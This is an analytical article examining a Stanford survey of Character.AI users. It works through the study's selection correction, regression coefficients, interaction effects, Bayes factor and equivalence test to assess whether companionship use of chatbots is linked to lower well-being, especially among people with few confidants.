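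However, they did not see users' conversations with the characters. A character's profile shows what its creator intended, but someone may choose a mafia boss for the story and end up telling him about a divorce. Reddit users who post about chatbots are also likely to be unusually keen on them or unusually troubled by them.

Zhang and her co-authors acknowledge in the preprint that people may use the language of relationships in romantic or sexual roleplay for entertainment, without relying on the chatbot for support. But they argue that such roleplay could still form habits, for example by leading people to expect real partners to be as responsive as a character. That is a reason to study roleplay but not to call all of it companionship, since romance novels might carry some of the same risk if the harm came from unrealistic expectations.

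Whether a chatbot is a companion depends on how a person treats it, and specifically on whether they are seeking something for themselves or for the character they play. In one donated chat, a prince and a goblin girl have swapped bodies and discuss their new lives, which is fiction even though it's romantic. In another, the user discusses a difficult childhood and neglectful parents with a sympathetic chatbot, which looks like companionship.

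Other examples are harder to classify. The supplement's examples of emotional support include a user who asks a wise being for help in overcoming timidity, carrying on a legacy and playing their part "in an ongoing conflict". This sounds like a fantasy hero speaking, and TopicGPT may have classified the hero's troubles as the user's. But a shy person might well choose to play a shy hero. One participant told the researchers that roleplaying with chatbots was a form of creative writing they were too embarrassed to try with people, and that it also gave them a sense of friendship they rarely felt with people.

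The self-disclosure labels could partly separate companionship from fiction. The researchers designed them to exclude what users say in character, so a narrower measure could count only companionship sessions in which users also talk about their own lives. This would miss people who take comfort in a character without confiding in it, but it would remove much of the pure fiction. A stronger association with well-being under that measure would suggest that attachment matters more than romantic content.

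### Who donated

Donors differed from other participants in several ways. An earlier version of the preprint gives these comparisons:

| | Donors | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| Average well-being score (1–7) | 4.36 | 4.90 |
| Average age | 28.0 | 31.4 |
| Single | 52.7% | 37.0% |
| Non-binary | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Average interaction intensity | −0.25 | 0.07 |
| Mainly used chatbots for entertainment | 65.8% | 30.3% |
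| Mainly used chatbots for productivity | 13.5% | 47.7% |
| Mainly used chatbots for companionship | 12.7% | 11.6% |

Donors and non-donors differed in well-being by about 0.4 standard deviations, and the gap remained in a regression that controlled for the other differences. In the same regression, donors had also used Character.AI for longer and were more willing to disclose. Neither the size of a user's close network nor choosing companionship as a main purpose clearly predicted donation.

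People who scored lower on interaction intensity were almost certainly more likely to donate their chat logs. The text of the supplement to *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* describes donors as having higher intensity, but this is almost certainly an error. The regression gives a coefficient of −0.57, with a confidence interval from −0.75 to −0.38, and both the table's caption and the averages above are consistent with the negative sign.

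Surprisingly, keener users were less willing to share their chats. Embarrassment could explain this, since they may have had more to hide. But nearly half of the non-donors said they used character chatbots mainly for productivity (getting help or information), which is an odd reason to use a platform for talking to fictional characters. Some of them may have been thinking of ChatGPT, or may have exaggerated their use of Character.AI to qualify for a paid survey, and so would have had few chats to donate. If they also tended to agree with survey statements regardless of content, that would help explain their higher intensity scores and perhaps some of their higher well-being.

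If so, the donors may be a better sample of real Character.AI users than the full survey is. But they are also a selected group, because installing the extension and uploading a data file take some technical confidence, and $20 is worth more to some people than to others. Only about 30 donors named companionship as their main purpose, so the logs contain few of the users the study focuses on.

### Correcting for who donated

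The researchers tried to correct for these differences with a *Heckman selection model*, which is meant to account for unmeasured factors that may affect both whether people donate and how happy they are. Loneliness on the day of the survey, for instance, might make someone more willing to share their chats. An association among donors could then partly reflect who chose to donate.

A Heckman model has two equations. One predicts who donates, using everybody in the survey. The other predicts well-being among the donors, with an extra term to allow for selection. With the coefficients in the supplement, the first equation is:

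z = −0.52 + 0.07 × tenure − 0.11 × male + 0.45 × non-binary − 0.01 × age + 0.32 × single

*Tenure* is how long the person has used Character.AI. A higher z means a higher chance of donating. For a single woman of 25 with average tenure, z is about −0.45, which corresponds to a 33% chance. For a woman of 45 in a relationship it is about −0.97, or 17%. (These are rough figures, because the published coefficients are rounded and the calculation takes average tenure as zero.)

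If the older woman donates anyway, something the equation leaves out probably pushed her to do so. The model estimates the size of that push from z:

λ = φ(z) / Φ(z)

Here φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and Φ(z) is the chance of donating. The result is about 1.1 for the younger woman and 1.5 for the older one. The second equation includes λ as another predictor of well-being. If donors with a large λ are less happy than their other characteristics predict, the model treats lower well-being as associated with the unmeasured factors that make donating more likely, and adjusts the other coefficients accordingly.

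For this to work well, the first equation should contain at least one variable that affects donation but has no direct effect on well-being. Here, all its variables (tenure, gender, age and relationship status) also appear in the well-being equation. λ is therefore calculated entirely from variables already in that equation, and the model can separate its effect from theirs only because the formula for λ is slightly nonlinear.

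Over the range of z that covers most participants, λ is close to a straight line. It falls by 0.38 as z rises from −1 to −0.5, and by another 0.34 from −0.5 to 0. A perfectly straight line would add nothing to a model that already includes age, gender and the other variables, so the correction depends heavily on the assumption that the unmeasured influences follow a bell curve. If they don't, the adjustment could be too large, too small or in the wrong direction.

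The equation also omits interaction intensity and self-disclosure, two of the strongest predictors of donation in the researchers' regression. The model accounts only for who donated, so it can't correct for donors withholding their most intimate chats, which would make companionship use look rarer than it is.

One of the Heckman models tested whether self-disclosure changed the link between the chat-log measure and well-being, but it did not produce a stable result. The researchers attributed this to the small number of donors. Weak information about selection could also have contributed.

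The researchers could have strengthened the Heckman correction simply by offering a randomly chosen half of the participants $10 for their chats and the other half $30. The size of the offer would have affected who donated but been unrelated to participants' well-being. Without that randomization, the correction offers little protection against selection bias, so the chat-log results are best read as associations among the people who chose to donate.

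## Companionship use and lower well-being

People who used chatbots for companionship reported lower well-being on all three of the study's measures. The regressions control for interaction intensity, age, gender, relationship status and time on Character.AI. The intervals in the table are approximations based on the sample sizes and the spread of the well-being scores.

| Measure | Coefficient | Approximate 95% interval | Who is compared |
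|---|---|---|---|
| Primary purpose | −0.48 | −0.71 to −0.25 | About 133 people who chose companionship and 1,000 who didn't |
| Description | −0.32 | −0.47 to −0.17 | About 577 people who used companionship words and 554 who didn't |
| Chat logs | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 | 237 donors with different shares of companionship sessions |

All three intervals lie below zero, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The agreement between measures also adds some support, because they have different weaknesses. Feeling lonely on the day of the survey might lead someone to tick the social option, but it can't change what they typed to a character a year earlier. However, all three results use the same well-being score, so if that score partly measures loneliness, all three are affected.

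### How large the difference is

The coefficient of −0.48 almost certainly represents a difference of about half a point on the seven-point scale. The study's preprint labels these coefficients β, a symbol often used for standardised coefficients, so a reader could easily mistake the figure for nearly half a standard deviation, which would be a larger difference.

The intercept shows that the well-being scores are in points, not standardised. It is the predicted score when every predictor is zero, and in the primary-purpose model it is 4.57, close to the average score of 4.79. If the researchers had standardised the scores, the average would be 0 and the intercept would be somewhere near it.

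The scores have a standard deviation of about 1.3, so a gap of 0.48 points is about 0.37 standard deviations. If you picked one companionship user and one other user at random, with the same intensity, age and so on, the companionship user would have the lower score about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no gap. The gap is about the same size as the coefficient for being single, which was −0.47 in the first version of the preprint.

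A gap of 0.48 points in the average adds up to about three points across the six statements. Those could be one point each on loneliness, support and belonging, in which case companionship users would be lonelier than others but just as satisfied with their lives.

The model explains 13.6% of the variation in well-being, and companionship use accounts for only a small part of that. To see how small, convert the coefficient to standard deviations. A yes/no variable that is "yes" for a share *p* of people has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.32 when p is 11.8%. Then:

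standardised coefficient = −0.48 × 0.32 / 1.3 ≈ −0.12

Squaring this gives the share of the variation in well-being that companionship use explains, about 1.4%. The figure is low partly because only one user in eight chose companionship, and a characteristic that uncommon can't explain much of the variation among all users, even if it makes a real difference to those who have it.

In *Reporting Summary*, a form published with the article, Zhang and Yang (2026) give 0.10 as the smallest standardised association they considered of interest. They calculate that the survey had an 80% chance of detecting an association of about 0.08. The main result only just passes the 0.10 threshold. Its value of −0.48 cannot be compared directly with 0.10 because the two numbers are in different units.

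The chat-log coefficient, −0.27, is in different units again. The researchers must have standardised the share of sessions that were companionship, so −0.27 is the difference in well-being for one standard deviation in that share. Otherwise it would be the whole gap between a donor with no companionship sessions and a donor with nothing else, and with only 237 donors, a gap that small would not have been significant at the 1% level, as this coefficient was.

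In those units, the primary-purpose and description coefficients are about −0.15 and −0.16 points. So the chat-log association may be the strongest of the three, although the first version of the preprint describes the association as strongest for people who name companionship as their main purpose. The intervals are too wide to rank the measures confidently, and the chat-log donors were a different group from the full sample.

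### Intensity and well-being

People with higher interaction intensity reported *higher* well-being. The coefficient was 0.27 in the primary-purpose model and 0.29 in the description model. Because the intensity score is an average of seven standardised items, its standard deviation is only about 0.74, so someone one standard deviation above average in intensity would score about 0.2 points higher on well-being. The intensity score mostly measures attachment and pride, so this result is weak evidence about hours of use.

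The positive association was absent among the donors. In the first version of the preprint, the coefficient in the chat-log model was −0.08, with an approximate interval from −0.30 to +0.14. That interval excludes 0.27, so the smaller sample probably doesn't fully explain the absence.

Keen users were happier in the full survey, but this association disappears among people who donated their chats. Doubtful respondents among the non-donors may have created it by agreeing with most statements, or donors may differ in how chatbots fit into their lives. Either way, the association is much less secure than the finding about companionship.

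Holding intensity constant also affects the size of the companionship result. The −0.48 compares companionship users with people who are equally attached to chatbots but use them for another purpose. If companionship users tend to be more attached, and attached users tend to be happier, then holding intensity constant widens the gap. This seems to have happened with the description measure. In the first version of the preprint, its coefficient was −0.32 in a model with intensity, but −0.22 in a model with self-disclosure instead.

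Holding intensity constant makes sense for asking whether the purpose of chatbot use matters apart from the amount of involvement. But suppose that talking to a character every evening gives a lonely man a routine he enjoys and is proud of. The regression attributes that benefit to intensity and any harm to companionship use. The smaller gap, estimated without holding intensity constant, is therefore a better measure of how companionship users are doing overall.

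### More intense companionship use

The researchers then tested whether the link between intensity and well-being was the same for both groups. On the primary-purpose measure it was not:

slope for other users = 0.30

slope for companionship users = 0.30 − 0.31 = −0.01

The table shows predicted well-being compared with an "other" user of average intensity. The predictions use a gap of −0.40 at average intensity, from the first version of the preprint, whose main coefficients are within 0.01 of those in the final version.

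| Interaction intensity | Other users | Companionship users | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation below average | −0.22 | −0.39 | −0.17 |
| Average | 0 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| One standard deviation above average | +0.22 | −0.41 | −0.63 |

The well-being gap between companionship users and other users grows with intensity of use, but only because the other users' scores rise. Companionship users report about the same well-being whether they are lightly or heavily involved. These numbers therefore contradict a heading in the first version of the preprint, "The more intense the companionship use, the lower the well-being".

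The nearly flat slope of −0.01 is uncertain. With about 133 companionship users, the interval around it runs from roughly −0.3 to +0.3, so intense companionship use could go with noticeably lower or higher well-being.

The researchers suggest that intensity reflects attachment, pride or dependence more than the amount of use, and that its meaning depends on what people use the chatbot for. That seems reasonable. A woman who writes fantasy adventures with chatbots may be sorry to lose them as she would any hobby, while a man with nobody else to talk to may be sorry because he depends on them. Both would give the same survey answer, and for companionship users the good and bad kinds of attachment could cancel out.

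But the interaction did not appear on the other two measures. In the first version of the preprint, the interaction term was 0.01 with the description measure and −0.13 with the chat-log measure, and neither was significant. Too few participants donated chat logs to conclude much from that result. But the description measure covers all 1,131 participants and splits them almost evenly, which makes an interaction easier to detect. The approximate interval for its interaction term is −0.2 to +0.2, which excludes −0.31.

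So the line flattens only for people who name companionship as their main purpose, not for the much larger group who call a chatbot a friend. Perhaps attachment stops being a good sign only when a chatbot is someone's main source of company. Or the other users' rising line may come from the doubtful respondents described above. Many of them said they used character chatbots for productivity, which would put them in the comparison group. Rerunning the regression without the productivity users would be an easy way to check this, since Zhang and Yang have made the survey data and code public.

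### Opening up to a chatbot

In relationships between people, self-disclosure usually helps. One person reveals something private, the other responds with understanding and perhaps shares something private too, and the two come to trust each other. The preprint cites a large body of research linking disclosure to closer relationships and better well-being.

Chatbots might seem even better suited to disclosure because they don't gossip or look shocked, and people can tell them things they would be ashamed to tell a friend. A chatbot should provide about as much benefit as a person if disclosure helps by putting a trouble into words, but it may provide much less if the benefit comes from how somebody else responds and the relationship that grows out of it.

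Across all users, willingness to disclose had hardly any association with well-being. The coefficient in the first version of the preprint was 0.07, just short of significance (p = 0.07). But on the primary-purpose measure, the association was negative for companionship users (slope −0.30) and positive for other users (slope 0.08).

The next table compares predicted scores with those of an "other" user of average willingness to disclose. One standard deviation is about 1.3 points on the seven-point agreement scale. The gap at the average again comes from the first version of the preprint.

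| Willingness to disclose | Other users | Companionship users | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation below average | −0.08 | +0.02 | +0.10 |
| Average | 0 | −0.28 | −0.28 |
| One standard deviation above average | +0.08 | −0.58 | −0.66 |

Companionship users who are fairly reserved with chatbots score about as high on well-being as everyone else. Those who are very comfortable confiding in chatbots score two-thirds of a point, or about half a standard deviation, lower than other users who are equally comfortable. This is the largest difference in this part of the study.

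With the description measure, the interaction term was smaller, at −0.11, and not significant. The analysis with the chat-log measure did not produce a stable result. The first version of the preprint attributes the lack of significance to sample size or to how each measure defines companionship. As with intensity, sample size can't explain the result for the description measure, so the definition probably does.

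The researchers have five usable tests of whether intensity or disclosure changes the companionship association, and two gave significant results. If there were no real interactions, five independent tests would produce at least one false positive 23% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵). A strict correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives 0.01. Only the disclosure result met this threshold, so it deserves more weight than the intensity result, though a replication in a new sample would be more informative than any correction.

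This result is harder to interpret because the disclosure scale probably also measures some social anxiety. Among people who come to chatbots mainly for company, those who score highest may be the most socially anxious, which could explain their lower well-being. For someone who uses chatbots for stories, agreeing that chatbots are easy to talk to may not indicate social anxiety.

### Why companionship users might be worse off

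Yutong Zhang and Dora Zhao suspect several causes for the link between companionship use and lower well-being, according to Stanford University's *AI companions may worsen loneliness for vulnerable users* (2026). Chatbots can't share experiences of their own, they may respond badly to someone in distress, and companies design them to keep people talking. Zhang compares AI companionship to a "social snack", which eases loneliness for a while but doesn't meet a person's long-term needs.

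The lack of reciprocity would explain why disclosure to a chatbot doesn't bring the usual benefits. By itself, it doesn't explain why the people who disclose most are less happy, or why this is true only of companionship users. The preprint's explanation is that these users expect empathy or care and are disappointed when the chatbot can't provide it. Someone playing a game doesn't have that expectation.

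Bad responses to distress could do more direct harm. If a woman tells a character that she can't cope and the character changes the subject, she may feel dismissed. According to the preprint, she may also put off asking a person who could help. The donated chats contain enough despair to make this a serious possibility. They also include the characters' replies, so the researchers could in principle have checked how often the characters responded badly. But when they used a language model to find disclosures, they instructed it to ignore the chatbot's messages, and their survey has no questions about the quality of the replies.

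The evidence gives less support to the third cause. If engaging design made companionship users worse off by keeping them talking, those with the highest intensity should have had the lowest well-being, and they did not. That isn't decisive, because intensity is a poor stand-in for hours and the estimate is very imprecise. The researchers did not measure any of the three causes directly, and the survey can't show that companionship use lowers well-being at all.

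#### Unhappiness may come first

An obvious alternative explanation is that unhappy people look for company. This could explain the gap even if chatbots had no effect on well-being, and a modest tendency would be enough. Assuming that well-being scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, the data would show a gap of 0.48 if about 17% of people with a score of 3 named companionship as their main purpose, compared with about 8% of people with a score of 6. Loneliness probably has at least some influence of this kind on why people talk to chatbots.

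The disclosure result fits this explanation at least as well as it fits the researchers' own, because people with more troubles have more to confide. A companionship user who is grieving or thinking about suicide will probably value being able to tell a chatbot, and will probably also report low well-being. The slope of −0.30 would then reflect troubles people already had, even if talking about them helps. One participant quoted in the supplement to *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* credited chatbots with helping them manage depression and loneliness. A one-time survey could count that person as evidence against companionship use because it wouldn't show that their well-being had improved.

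Both directions may be true at once. Stanford University describes a vicious circle in which isolated people turn to chatbots, see less of other people as a result and become lonelier. PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* reports that a separate study, which followed people over time, reached a similar but tentative conclusion. The researchers urged caution because their analyses were exploratory. In such a circle, part of the 0.48 would be a cause of companionship use and part a consequence, and a single survey can't separate the two.

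#### Other causes of both

A third factor could also lower well-being and lead people to companionship. How much of the gap it would produce is a simple product:

gap produced = difference in how common the factor is × difference it makes to well-being

Suppose depression lowers the well-being score by 1.5 points, and 35% of companionship users are depressed compared with 15% of other users. Depression would then produce a gap of 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.30 points, well over half of the observed 0.48. Depression would have to affect 47% of companionship users to produce the whole gap. It may not explain that much alone, but social anxiety, bereavement, unemployment and chronic illness could each contribute.

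The regressions can't remove these shares, because the survey had no questions about the factors behind them. It measured even the factors it did cover only roughly. For example, a man who enjoys living alone and a man whose wife left him last month both count as single. Controlling for relationship status adjusts for the average difference between single people and others, but not for the difference between these two men.

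The main models do not control for close network size. When the researchers controlled for it instead of intensity, the coefficients in the first version of the preprint shrank to −0.22 for primary purpose and −0.14 for descriptions. Some of that drop comes from leaving out intensity, but the size of the gap clearly depends a good deal on which variables the researchers control for, which is a reason to doubt that the list of controls is complete.

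Much of the variation also remains unexplained, and missing factors could account for it. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots for *The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship*, and their model explained about half of the variation in loneliness. Loneliness is a narrower outcome than the well-being score, so the comparison with 13.6% is loose, but it suggests that a fuller set of questions can explain much more of the difference between lonely users and others.

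Statistical controls cannot establish the direction of cause and effect. Comparing people of the same age, gender and relationship status does not show whether the unhappier ones became unhappy before or after they began talking to chatbots for company.

In the preprint's limitations section, the researchers acknowledge that reverse causation and leftover confounding prevent them from establishing cause and effect. They are less careful elsewhere in the first version, for example when they suggest that intense companionship use "may be psychologically costly". To learn more about the direction of causation, they recommend following people over time and randomly assigning some of them to use chatbots for companionship. Zhang and colleagues have since followed people over time in their follow-up.

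## What the study shows about people with few close contacts

People with few friends and relatives to confide in were somewhat more likely to use chatbots mainly for companionship, and they reported lower well-being whatever they used chatbots for. The study found no evidence that companionship use goes with a larger drop in well-being for them than for well-connected people, although Stanford HAI's announcement could be read as saying it does. For example, a widower with one friend and a student with ten might both score a quarter of a point lower when they use chatbots for company. The widower could still be more likely to use chatbots this way and have lower well-being overall, but companionship use would be no worse for him than for the student.

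The coefficients in this section are per standard deviation of close network size, which is about two points on the scale from 2 to 12. The researchers can't have entered the raw scores, because the model would then predict an average well-being above 7, the top of its scale. Someone with two relatives and two friends to confide in scores 6, close to the average. Someone with one of each scores 4, about one standard deviation lower, and is described below as having "few confidants". Someone with three or four of each scores 8, about one standard deviation higher, and is described as having "many". Neither score is at an end of the scale.

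### Who turns to chatbots for company

People with larger networks were less likely to choose companionship as their main purpose, by three percentage points for each standard deviation of network size (a coefficient of −0.03). Overall, 11.8% of participants chose companionship, and the model predicts a share of about 15% among people with few confidants and 9% among people with many. That is a sizeable relative difference, but about 85% of people with few confidants would still choose something else. Network size explains less than 1% of the variation in who chose companionship.

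The other two measures add little evidence. In the first version of the study's preprint, the coefficient for the description measure was also −0.03, but it was not statistically significant. About half of all participants used companionship words, and a share near 50% varies more from sample to sample than one near 12%, so a three-point difference is harder to distinguish from chance. The coefficient for the chat-log measure was 0.00, but 237 donors are too few to detect such a weak link. The finding therefore depends mainly on the single-choice question, where people may choose the social option because they lack company.

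People with fewer confidants were also slightly more willing to disclose to chatbots, by about a tenth of a standard deviation (−0.10). This result reflects how comfortable people felt disclosing, rather than what they told the chatbots. Someone with one confidant has more reason than most to agree that a chatbot is easier to open up to.

Network size had almost no association with interaction intensity. The coefficient was 0.01 in the first version, with an uncertainty of about 0.04 either way for 1,131 participants. The preprint suggests that isolated people use chatbots for particular emotional needs instead of using them more in general. The near-zero coefficient fits that explanation, but the intensity score includes a question about chatbot confidants that is nearly identical to one used to measure network size. People who count confidants generously will score higher on both, which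 could hide a tendency for isolated people to use chatbots more.

The survey also can't show whether isolated people are more likely to start using Character.AI, since everyone surveyed was already a user. Isolation may matter much more for who signs up than for what they do afterwards.

### Lower well-being whatever the use

In the full survey, each additional standard deviation of network size was associated with a well-being score 0.49 to 0.51 points higher, whether the model included intensity, main purpose or relationship descriptions. The gap between people with few and many confidants is about one point on the seven-point scale, or three-quarters of a standard deviation in well-being scores. This is about twice the main gap between companionship users and others. Among people who donated chats, the coefficient for network size was a larger 0.76 in the first version of the preprint.

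Some of this difference comes from the overlap between network size and the three well-being statements about relationships, but probably not all of it. A difference of 0.5 in the average is 3 points across the six statements. If network size had no association with life satisfaction or mood, the three relationship statements would have to account for all 3 points, or one point each. Dividing one point by each statement's standard deviation, from the supplement to *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*, gives correlations with network size of 0.53 for loneliness, 0.75 for support and 0.58 for belonging. Those would be very high for single survey statements, so people with more confidants are probably also more satisfied or in better moods.

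According to the preprint, this finding matches a long line of research on human relationships. The same gap would probably appear among people who have never used a chatbot. Isolated companionship users will therefore have low scores on average, even if companionship use has no effect on their well-being.

### Is companionship use worse for isolated people?

To find out, the researchers added an interaction term between companionship use and network size. With the primary-purpose measure, the relevant part of the model is:

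well-being = … − 0.22 × companionship use + 0.49 × network size + 0.07 × (companionship use × network size)

The table shows predicted well-being compared with someone who has an average network and another main purpose.

| Confidants | Other users | Companionship users | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few (one relative, one friend) | −0.49 | −0.78 | −0.29 |
| Average (two of each) | 0 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
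| Many (three or four of each) | +0.49 | +0.34 | −0.15 |

The gap is a little larger for people with few confidants, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.51). If the gap did not depend on how many confidants people have, about half of all samples would still show a difference at least this large in either direction.

The 95% interval for the interaction is wide, from −0.14 to 0.28. If the true value is 0.28, companionship users with few confidants would score half a point lower than similar people who use chatbots for other things, while those with many confidants would score about the same. If it is −0.14, the gap would be 0.08 points for people with few confidants and 0.36 for people with many. These possibilities have very different implications for isolated users, and the survey data are too imprecise to distinguish between them.

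This uncertainty arises because few participants had small networks and also chose companionship. If network scores roughly follow a bell curve, about 300 participants had a score of 4 or less, and only about 45 of them would have chosen companionship. Far more participants count as companionship users under the description measure. In the first version, the interaction term was 0.01 for that measure and −0.02 for the chat-log measure. Both are close to zero, which makes a large interaction less likely.

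According to the introduction of the preprint's first version, companionship predicted lower well-being "most strongly for users with limited real-world support", but in the results section the interaction was correctly reported as negligible. The final version adds two tests of whether the data support the *absence* of an interaction.

#### The Bayes factor

A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predicted the data:

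Bayes factor = probability of the data if there is no interaction / probability of the data if there is one

The researchers report a Bayes factor of 6.55, meaning the data were 6.55 times as probable if there was no interaction as if there was one. By the usual conventions, a Bayes factor between 3 and 10 is moderate evidence. Someone who began by thinking the two hypotheses equally likely should now put the probability of no interaction at 87% (6.55 / 7.55), and someone who began 75% confident that there was an interaction should put it at 69%.

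However, "there is an interaction" predicts nothing until someone specifies how large it might be. A hypothesis that expects huge interactions does badly when the estimate is 0.07, while one that expects small interactions does almost as well as no interaction. Suppose the hypothesis spreads its expectations in a bell curve around zero with standard deviation τ. Then, approximately:

Bayes factor = √(1 + τ²/s²) × exp(−(z²/2) × τ²/(τ² + s²))

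Here *s* is the standard error of the interaction, about 0.107 judging from its interval, and *z* is the estimate divided by *s*, about 0.65. The results for different values of τ are:

| Typical size of interaction expected (τ) | Bayes factor for no interaction |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2 |
| 0.2 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 3.9 |
| 0.9 | 6.9 |

On this calculation, expecting interactions of nearly 0.9 points gives a figure of 6.55, and an interaction that size is larger than the association between network size and well-being. The researchers may have set up their test differently, but the table shows how much the result depends on the alternative hypothesis. An interaction of 0.2 would matter, because companionship users with few confidants would be 0.42 points worse off and those with many only 0.02, but the data are hardly enough to tell an interaction of that size from none.

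#### The equivalence test

Lakens (2017) warns in *Equivalence Tests* that researchers often wrongly conclude an effect is absent because a result is not significant. An equivalence test is one remedy. No test can show an effect is exactly zero, but a researcher can choose the smallest effect that would matter and test whether the true effect is smaller. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives an example from back pain. Patients who mark their pain on a 100-millimetre line say they feel slightly better when the mark moves by about 9 millimetres, so researchers running a trial could treat smaller differences as unimportant.

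The procedure consists of two one-sided tests. One checks that the effect is above the lower bound and the other that it is below the upper bound, and both must succeed. The Stanford team set the bounds at −0.10 and 0.10 and concluded that the interaction fell between them.

This looks impossible at first, because the interval from −0.14 to 0.28 extends beyond both bounds. The statistic for the upper bound would be:

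t = (0.07 − 0.10) / 0.107 ≈ −0.3

It would have to be about −1.65 or lower to pass. The preprint reports −3.15.

The likely explanation is that the researchers used different units for the test. If they standardised well-being and companionship use as well as network size, every coefficient would be multiplied by the standard deviation of companionship use (0.32) and divided by that of well-being (about 1.3). The estimate becomes 0.017 and its standard error 0.026, which gives:

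t = (0.017 − 0.10) / 0.026 ≈ −3.2

That matches the reported figure apart from rounding, so the test is probably sound. But its bounds of ±0.10 are much wider than they look, because they convert back to about ±0.41 points of well-being for each standard deviation of network size. That is almost twice the companionship gap of 0.22 in the same model.

The test therefore rules out only large interactions. With an interaction of +0.41, companionship users with few confidants would score 0.63 points below other users with few confidants, and those with many would score 0.19 points above other users with many. With −0.41, the pattern would be reversed. The study gives good evidence against differences that extreme, but it doesn't show that companionship use is equally bad, or equally harmless, for isolated and well-connected people. The ordinary interval, from −0.14 to 0.28, is narrower than the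 converted bounds, so it is more informative than the test.

#### What this means for compensation

In the table, companionship users with few confidants score 0.29 points lower than equally isolated people who use chatbots for other things, whereas social compensation predicts that they would score higher. A rough calculation from the published figures gives an interval for this difference from about −0.55 to just below zero, so the companionship users are unlikely to be better off.

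The results for people with few close contacts are the study's best evidence against the idea that chatbots make up for a lack of close relationships. However, people who use chatbots for companionship may have been lonelier to begin with than others who have just as few confidants.

### Heavy use among people with few confidants

The results look quite different for interaction intensity. People with higher intensity reported higher well-being, and here the interaction with network size was significant, at −0.11. The relevant part of the model is approximately:

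well-being = … + 0.25 × intensity + 0.51 × network size − 0.11 × (intensity × network size)

For someone with few confidants and heavy use, this gives 0.25 − 0.51 + 0.11 = −0.15. The other cells in the next table use the same calculation, and all values are relative to a user who is average on both measures.

| Confidants | Light use | Heavy use | Heavy minus light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few | −0.87 | −0.15 | +0.72 |
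| Many | +0.37 | +0.65 | +0.28 |
| Many minus few | +1.24 | +0.80 | |

"Heavy" and "light" users score one unit above and below the average for intensity. The standard deviation of that score is only about 0.74, so a heavy user is more involved with chatbots than about nine in ten participants. If heavy and light were defined as one standard deviation above and below the average, the advantage for heavy users with few confidants would be about 0.53 instead of 0.72.

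The researchers emphasise the bottom row, where having many confidants goes with a well-being score 1.24 points higher among light users but only 0.80 points higher among heavy users. They take this as a sign that heavy chatbot use weakens the benefit people get from human relationships, as social substitution predicts.

The last column instead suggests social compensation, in which chatbots most help the people who have the least human company. Among people with few confidants, heavy users score 0.72 points higher than light users, compared with a difference of only 0.28 points among well-connected people.

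Substitution and compensation both fit the results because they explain the same shortfall. If the advantages of heavy use and of many confidants added up, well-connected heavy users would score 1.09 (−0.87 + 0.72 + 1.24). They score 0.65, which is 0.44 lower. The difference could arise because friends do less good for people who are absorbed in chatbots (substitution) or because chatbots do less good for people who already have friends (compensation). The regression has a single coefficient for this shortfall, −0.11, and estimating it more precisely would not show which explanation is right.

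The first version of the preprint makes a stronger claim, that intense use can also lower well-being for people with larger networks. The table rules this out, because well-connected heavy users score higher than well-connected light users. In the model, heavy use goes with lower well-being only for people more than 2.3 standard deviations above the average network size, a score above 10 out of 12. Very few participants can have had that many confidants.

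It is also too early to conclude that isolated people should use chatbots more. The intensity score is a poor measure of hours of use, and isolated people who enjoy chatbots may become heavier users than those who get nothing out of them. The well-being scale also has a ceiling, so people with many friends have less room to score higher, which could produce some of the negative statistical interaction.

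Most of the heavy users with few confidants probably named a main purpose other than companionship, and among companionship users, intensity had almost no association with well-being. The people with few confidants who do relatively well may be those with an absorbing hobby, such as writing fantasy adventures with a chatbot, rather than those who rely on a chatbot as a friend. Testing this would require estimating an interaction between companionship use, intensity and network size, but the study's sample of about 45 companionship users with few confidants is too small for that.

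According to the preprint, isolated people do turn to chatbots for companionship, as the social compensation hypothesis predicts, but this doesn't make up for their lack of human support. It presents substitution as a better explanation. The conclusion that chatbots don't make up for missing support is reasonable for companionship use, where isolated users show no sign of a benefit. The case for substitution is weaker because it relies on the ambiguous intensity result.

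Zhang and colleagues did not resolve this in their follow-up, which measured time spent with people in person rather than the number of confidants. They list offline social support among the factors for future research. Many of their participants had probably answered the questions about confidants in the first survey, so the researchers may already have the data for a first attempt at answering the question.

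### Single and non-binary users

In the first version of the preprint, single people were 5 percentage points less likely than people in relationships to name companionship as their main purpose for using chatbots. If lack of human company leads people to chatbots, they should have been more likely to do so. Single people also had lower interaction intensity (−0.20). The other two measures of companionship showed no clear difference between the two groups.

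Doubtful respondents among the non-donors, who were more often in relationships and reported higher intensity, might explain some of this. Being single may also be a poor sign of loneliness, or people in unhappy relationships may have their own reasons to seek company from a chatbot.

Single people reported lower well-being, by 0.51 points in a model without network size and by 0.41 points in one that included it, so having fewer confidants seems to explain about a fifth of the difference. The questions about confidants covered only relatives and friends, so someone whose main confidant is an unmarried partner may not have known where to count that partner.

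Non-binary participants were 19 percentage points more likely than women to choose companionship. This is by far the largest difference between groups, but the estimate comes from only about 60 people, and the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 27 points. However, non-binary participants were less involved with chatbots overall, with intensity scores 0.38 lower than women's.

A shortage of confidants doesn't seem to explain the 19-point difference, which comes from a model that already controls for network size. Non-binary participants also reported lower well-being than women, and the gap grew from 0.39 to 0.53 points when the researchers controlled for network size instead of self-disclosure. It would have shrunk if a shortage of confidants were the cause. People with several friends might still find a chatbot attractive if they feel misunderstood by those around them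 or fear their judgement, but the survey did not cover either possibility.

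## How the finding was reported

The survey doesn't show that AI companions do the most harm to isolated people, though many people read that in press coverage of the study. Companionship use was not associated with a clearly larger drop in well-being for people with few confidants than for anyone else. The researchers made the claim about isolated people in their first draft, and it continued to circulate after they dropped it.

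### The claim in the preprint

The researchers posted the first version of the preprint in June 2025. They wrote in the abstract that companionship use was associated with lower well-being, particularly when people used chatbots intensively, disclosed a lot to them or lacked strong human support. The regressions gave some support for the first two conditions but none for the third, because the interaction between companionship use and network size was not significant on any of the three measures.

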